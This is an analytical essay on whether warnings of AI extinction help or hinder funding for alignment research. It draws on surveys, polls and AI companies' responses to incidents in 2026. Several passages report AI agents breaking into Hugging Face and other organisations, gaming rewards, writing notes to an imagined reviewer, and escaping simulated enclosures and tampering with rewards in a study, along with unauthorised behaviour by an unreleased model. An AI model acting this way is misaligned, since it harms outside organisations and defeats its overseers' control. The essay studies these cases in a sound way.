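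Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. The adjusted *p* is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

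| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
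| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is about 6% of the scale's range, which is modest but reasonable for five headlines. Most of the effects on ratings of immediate harms were also positive, but only one was statistically significant.

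The exception is the second experiment, where ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a critic could fairly cite it as a sign that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms. But the third experiment repeated the question with more people, who each rated every kind of outcome instead of one picked at random, and found a slight effect in the opposite direction. Across all groups, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

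This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or jobs, but it doesn't settle the dispute about money. Participants could rate every risk as more worrying, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and grantmakers have limited budgets. Participants also saw the headlines only once, not over years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, notes that the result leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made well-documented harms less visible.

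How people describe extinction risk may matter too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that extinction talk could distract people somewhat if it is abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist and openly plays down current harms. A researcher who describes a future takeover and also mentions biased hiring software is less likely to distract people than one who calls the software trivial.

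### Which warnings make people act

People can believe a warning and still do nothing. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to see which would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

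Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. This prevented people from rating every message highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

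Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to do worse, though the result does support the campaign strategy they recommend. They explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and respond poorly to dangers unconnected to their own experience. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

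The test measured which message people prefer, not how each one changes their behaviour compared with hearing nothing, so finishing last doesn't show that a message does harm. An extinction warning could move a few people to act and still lose to a message about jobs that moves many more. The test also came before the events of 2026, so its participants had no example of hundreds of agents breaking into a company's servers.

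By the following summer, researchers had that example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. The most persuasive story began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and then turned to future catastrophe. The groups were small and had no control, so the result is more useful to campaigners as an idea to test than as a measurement. It suggests that people take a large danger more seriously when they are shown a smaller one first.

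### Support for paying for research

Two polls found that Americans support rules on AI, but neither included a question about whether taxpayers should fund alignment research. In a survey that Gallup carried out with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that mandatory safety standards were more popular than every alternative it offered. The institute campaigns for such standards, so its poll deserves less trust than an independent one, but Gallup also found strong support for safety rules.

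The closest evidence is an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). In it, 61.2% supported research involving AI, 52.1% supported industry funding for it and 46.5% supported federal funding, while 32.2% opposed federal funding. These figures are for AI research in general, including research that makes AI more powerful, so someone frightened of AI might well oppose it and still want money for safety. The results for particular groups are unreliable because the report prints almost the same breakdown by party and age for two different questions.

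People in the same survey favoured safety, transparency and accountability as principles to guide AI research. This is consistent with demand for safety research, but it is far from approval of a budget.

The experiment a doubter needs would be fairly cheap. Researchers would show one group an extinction warning, a second group a report about agents breaking into a company, and a third group nothing. They would then ask everyone how much of a fixed research budget should go to alignment and interpretability, and what they would cut to pay for it. If about half the public supported such funding, a simple comparison would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment was about that large, but it asked about harms rather than money.

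### The claim that warnings backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology. In an October 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they went further, describing extinction warnings as sincere but "simply wrong and counterproductive to AI safety". They agree with the people giving the warnings that governments spend far too little on preventing disasters, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse, and they ask whether more urgent warnings lead to better policy.

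Their case rests partly on the difference between concern and priority. Many people express concern about AI when asked about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But few people bring it up unprompted. Gallup (2026) regularly asks the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Narayanan and Kapoor say that about half a percent of respondents name AI or advances in computing, and they suspect that most of those people have something like a local data centre in mind.

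A politician can therefore ignore AI with little political risk, even though four in five voters want safety rules. This is a serious obstacle to a law that the industry opposes, but a smaller one to research grants. Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that elites and institutions decide most policy on subjects the public seldom thinks about, and officials can approve a few tens of millions for research without a public campaign. The British taskforce came about this way. A science minister's support may therefore do more to secure research money than public support.

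In their review of safety papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say the focus on extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public into thinking that safety research is only about extinction, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who reject the predictions. They also suggest that a broader framing could bring in more funding.

Their review shows that a lot of safety research has other aims, but it doesn't measure any of the three harms. Resistance had the most visible evidence in autumn 2026. Many left-leaning critics dismissed the warnings as scare tactics. Some people called them a conspiracy to raise share prices, and in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013. But nobody has shown that these critics would have supported safety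 research if they had heard a calmer argument.

The promise of more funding is also plausible, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's own backers included Schmidt Sciences and British public research funds. Leicht similarly argues that a policy group that presents itself as an AI safety group has very few places to apply for money, while one that works on national security or labour has many more. He also warns that safety groups look so alike from outside that a failure by one damages them all. His example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, which some groups backed as hard as they could. When the effort backfired, the other groups suffered too.

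Some campaigners want to go further and build a mass movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The article argues for allying with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. Leicht objects that such a coalition would end up dropping extinction risk, and that the demands that draw crowds don't always make good policy.

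His first objection should not trouble a doubter, who loses little if the movement stops talking about extinction. The second should, because a broader coalition could do a great deal for regulation but almost nothing for interpretability. A movement against data centres, for example, might win a halt to construction and have no interest in how a model represents the concept of deception.

Extinction warnings could also hurt the research by provoking violence. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that belief in a coming apocalypse makes people more willing to take extreme action. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had earlier said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. One case can't establish how much the rhetoric contributed, and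 Transformer replies that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to comparable attacks on oil executives. Such violence could discredit everyone who works on the problem, but there is no sign yet that anyone has lost a grant because of it.

### Attention that the break-in did not get

People who defend the warnings can point to a case in which less apocalyptic news drew little attention. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the Hugging Face break-in made only a few headlines and drew orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's resignation did two months later. They explain that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is a visceral subject.

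Ball points out that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had given much the same warning years before, and he suspects that Coxon's posts were a final straw amid growing unease. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety researchers, frustrated by the response to the break-in, were ready to speak to the press as soon as they had a newsworthy event. They also mention the public's discovery that many executives fear a disaster and keep building anyway. So the break-in may have contributed to the attention that Coxon received, though an extinction warning triggered it.

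Attention helps people who want research, because a minister can't fund work on a problem they have never heard of. But Coxon's posts drew attention mainly to whether everyone will die. Big Technology complains that people were hearing only two opinions, that AI has a good chance of killing us all and that the warnings are marketing. Someone who thought the warnings were marketing would have little reason to pay for alignment research, and someone who believed them might prefer to stop the companies altogether.

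A calmer warning might not have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is pandemics. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned, with evidence, that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Covid arrived within months, yet even afterwards governments paid only a fraction of what was needed. This may be because voters rarely reward anyone for preventing a disaster, which may matter more than how loudly people describe it.

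A doubter who speaks up therefore has little reason to worry about losing defence contracts or venture capital, but some reason to be careful with philanthropists. Doubters can reduce that risk by giving funders another reason to pay for the research when they dispute the extinction claim. A grantmaker who hears only that extinction by 2036 is very unlikely has a reason to spend less. If the doubter adds that companies are about to give agents access to payroll systems and nobody can test whether the agents will obey the rules, the grantmaker also learns which tests to fund.

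## Check whether extinction warnings change what AI companies do

AI companies decide what their own researchers work on, and outsiders can rarely do the same work because they don't see how a company trains its models. If the companies fund alignment and interpretability because their founders and staff fear catastrophe, a doubter who talked them out of that fear might harm the research more than one who cost the field a grant. That risk is much smaller if the companies fund the research because faulty models lose them money.

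### Four possible drivers

A company could move money or staff towards safety because of incidents, customers, the law or fear of catastrophe. We would expect the timing and the kind of work to differ depending on the cause.

| Driver | When the company should act | What it should pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Fear among founders and employees | Before anything goes wrong, as models become more capable | Supervising systems cleverer than people, and slowing down |
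| Incidents | Within weeks of a failure | Containment and monitoring, then research on the cause |
| Customers | When complaints or lost sales appear | Less flattery, fewer lies and more reliable agents |
| Law | Shortly before a duty takes effect, or when a lawsuit threatens | Whatever the rule specifies, usually reports and audits |

In practice the four overlap. Worried staff will treat a small break-in as a preview of a large one, so such an incident may lead to more research at a company that employs many worried people. Competition works against all four, because a company that spends money and time on safety can fall behind a rival.

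### Founders who feared what they were building

Fear of catastrophe helped create several of the companies that now build the most capable models. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told Persuasion that the company's scientific founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, met at a safety lecture. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman first discussed founding OpenAI in 2015, they wanted to be more responsible than DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough.

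So the fear led to capability work as well as safety work, and each new company added a competitor. With less fear, AI might have developed more slowly, but other companies had commercial reasons to build the same technology, and nobody knows how much later it would have arrived.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's part in this history. He thinks a careful company can get its rivals to adopt better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

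### The superalignment pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team was the large commitment by an AI company most openly based on fear of extinction. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI more intelligent than all humans combined. It warned that such a system could pose an existential risk, and promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

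For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the work of the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. All of them said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

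The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the team's share of total computing power might have been much smaller than 20%, because the figure was based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled them every year, it would have 800 by the fourth year, and 20 units would be 2.5% of the total. Five units would be about 0.6%.

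The team of about 25 produced some research, including a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Most of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage worsened after Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and they thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for computing time. One source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start. Fortune (2024) later named eight more researchers who had left, including OpenAI cofounder John Schulman.

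Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that they wanted to focus on testing models under development rather than on theories about making future ones safe. A doubter may prefer that, because tests on real models can reduce ordinary harms. But the case also shows that fear of extinction may not protect a research budget. That fear led OpenAI to start the team and publicly promise it chips, but the team did not get the chips it was promised.

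### What Anthropic did before the summer of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more capable models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei was still warning of serious risks, so competition is a better explanation for the change than a loss of fear.

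In the same months, however, Anthropic did alignment work that no public incident had prompted. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says staff found Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy.

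By spring the company was producing training environments (the tasks a model practises on) faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists alignment research from March on making audits harder for a model to distinguish from real use, and on an automated agent that designs safety training.

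Customer demand could explain some of this, because nobody who buys a coding assistant wants comments addressed to an imaginary reviewer. But most customers would never notice a model that had learned to hide its reasoning, so fear of what later models might do better explains why companies protect the chain of thought.

Anthropic's largest known shift of staff also began before the incidents. In early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped work on most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move alongside the summer's training pauses, but the move came first, and Fortune (2026) also dates its start to April. Anthropic's reason was that Mythos had become worth stealing and that its own use of agents had outgrown its defences. The company was acting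 ahead of a threat, but its concern was hackers more than extinction. It let the effort displace other work "including research" where necessary, so the move may have reduced alignment research for a while.

### From the break-in to the end of the year

The table lists the main decisions after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The judgements in the last column are based mostly on the companies' own statements.

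| Decision | What came first | Reason given | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in, a week earlier | The world may need a way to slow AI | No research directly |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, July to September | Incidents | Time to improve monitoring and isolation | Mainly security and delay, with some alignment research at Anthropic |
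| Amodei's essay and promise of embedded evaluators, September | Incidents, combined with fear | AI is speeding up its own development, and agents have attacked outsiders | Outside checks, and a call for time for research |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Researchers' concerns about the model's behaviour | Unauthorised behaviour | Delay |
| White House accord, September | Incidents and the companies' own promises | Stronger internal controls | Outside auditing |
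| Anthropic's training delay, announced in November | No incident, according to Amodei | A higher standard of safety and security | Staff for both alignment and security |

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers of an open letter, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The organisers may have started before OpenAI's disclosure, since a week is a short time to collect so many names. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement places the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), so the endorsement committed it to very little. A slowdown could give alignment researchers more time, but it wouldn't fund their work.

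Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI said many tasks involving its Astra models would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. This prioritized existing alignment researchers but didn't add new ones. OpenAI also built monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

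OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and paused riskier training for several weeks, to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems.

Anthropic also studied the cause by training a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. It then gave the model simulated hacking tests, in which a second language model made up the response to every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports the view that rewarding cheating can produce more dangerous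 habits. But the tests were simulated, and the researchers used only flawed environments, whereas Anthropic had flagged little more than a tenth of its normal training mix as flawed.

Anthropic was also using interpretability methods to check whether the models involved had realised they were on the real internet. In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, and said it had added tests for it, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. In this case an incident led to alignment research, which a doubter can welcome without believing anything about extinction.

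An incident doesn't guarantee such a response. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. DeepMind leads Google's AI work, and its founders' fears about AI didn't guarantee prompt disclosure either.

**Amodei's essay.** Coxon's posts warning of extinction probably didn't cause Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, even though Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and the essay came out that weekend. Anthropic had already written on 31 August that it would say more about pacing within weeks, and Altman had talked about pacing in July. The posts may still have affected when the essay appeared or how many people read it.

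Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI now contributes heavily to building its successors and because he sees the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of worse to come. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who doubts extinction claims can share that fear, because this harm is ordinary in the sense used here. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists alignment and interpretability among the work he wants companies to do with that time.

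*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the rules, but a weaker reason to doubt that its fear is sincere, because the company could have sold its shares without promising to let outsiders inspect it.

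Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space and internal access at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions and doesn't let them see the model's architecture. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls the promise excellent but says it hasn't entirely held up in practice.

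This may still be the most useful change of the year for a doubter. The evaluators are supposed to check how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Until now, outsiders have mostly had to rely on the company's account of its training. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while staff worked on safety and security. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Fear of extinction, incidents and customer demand would each be a reason to halt the release, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. The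 known result was a delay, though OpenAI will presumably need some alignment work to correct the fault.

The following day OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it is a poor test of what a law would do. Existing law has had some effect, mostly on paperwork. thezvi says that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, that is separate from the policy it actually follows.

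On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that over 100 more were following. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is the strongest evidence from 2026 that fear can lead a company to act early.

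*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, complicates that reading. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share-sale documents it filed on 26 October, saying the delay was to protect the model from theft. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and new products continued to appear on time. *Same Song, New Ticker* still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The law did not require the delay, but that risk made Anthropic's account of it more believable.

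Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. It had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Alignment and security research are exempt, so in principle those researchers can use the newest model two weeks before capabilities researchers can. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate self-improving AI from a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

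### Would companies pay for the research anyway?

A doubter would be partly right to think that outside funding is unnecessary because companies need models that work. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic discarded three days of training without any public pressure.

But a company with a reason to do the work may still not do enough of it. Anthropic knew that flawed training environments encourage cheating and could afford to check them, yet it built environments faster than it could inspect them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use.

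Companies have less reason to prevent harm to people who don't buy from them. Anthropic's security drive in April reduced access to its model weights and customer data, but the company admits that it overlooked tests run by outside partners, in which Claude later broke into other organisations. The oversight is what one would expect if a company looks first at what it could lose itself, though one case can't prove that incentives were the cause. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he also wants regulation because he doesn't think liability is enough.

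Companies also have less reason to fund research when rivals can copy the findings. Suppose a study of how unwanted behaviors spread during training would cost $20 million, and its results would save each of four companies $8 million in lost sales and prevent $7 million in damage each would do to outsiders. The study is worth $60 million in total, but no company will fund it alone to save $8 million. If the law made each company pay for the damage it does to outsiders, the saving would rise to $15 million, still less than the cost. If all four split the cost, each would pay $5 million to save $8 million, even without liability. An outside funder could also pay for the whole study.

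Companies do publish some findings of this kind. Anthropic designed its own simulations using details that OpenAI had released about the Hugging Face break-in. One explanation is Amodei's race to the top, in which a reputation for safety attracts good researchers. If he is right, fear of catastrophe affects companies partly through hiring. A doubter who persuaded young researchers that the danger was overblown would then weaken one incentive to publish. The evidence for this is mainly Amodei's own account. thezvi adds that candidates may praise a safety practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

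Competition limits how cautious companies will be voluntarily. OpenAI said in November that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. OpenAI proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models. If adopted, such a rule would give every company a commercial reason to fund interpretability and oversight, whatever its staff believed about extinction.

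Most of the figures needed to determine how much companies would spend on alignment research unprompted are missing. Anthropic says it has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to risk, but that phrase doesn't specify an amount. Its staffing figures are self-reported and combine alignment with security and monitoring. The 18,000 security flaws it says it fixed this autumn don't measure alignment research. Outsiders can count published papers, but not the work that a company keeps private or never starts. For computing power, the best outside evidence is still what Kahn's anonymous sources said about a team that OpenAI disbanded in 2024.

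Embedded evaluators could fill much of this gap by publishing the share of staff and computing power that each company gives to alignment and interpretability every year, counting ordinary security separately. A doubter could then see whether the research grows after warnings, after incidents or only when a product fails.
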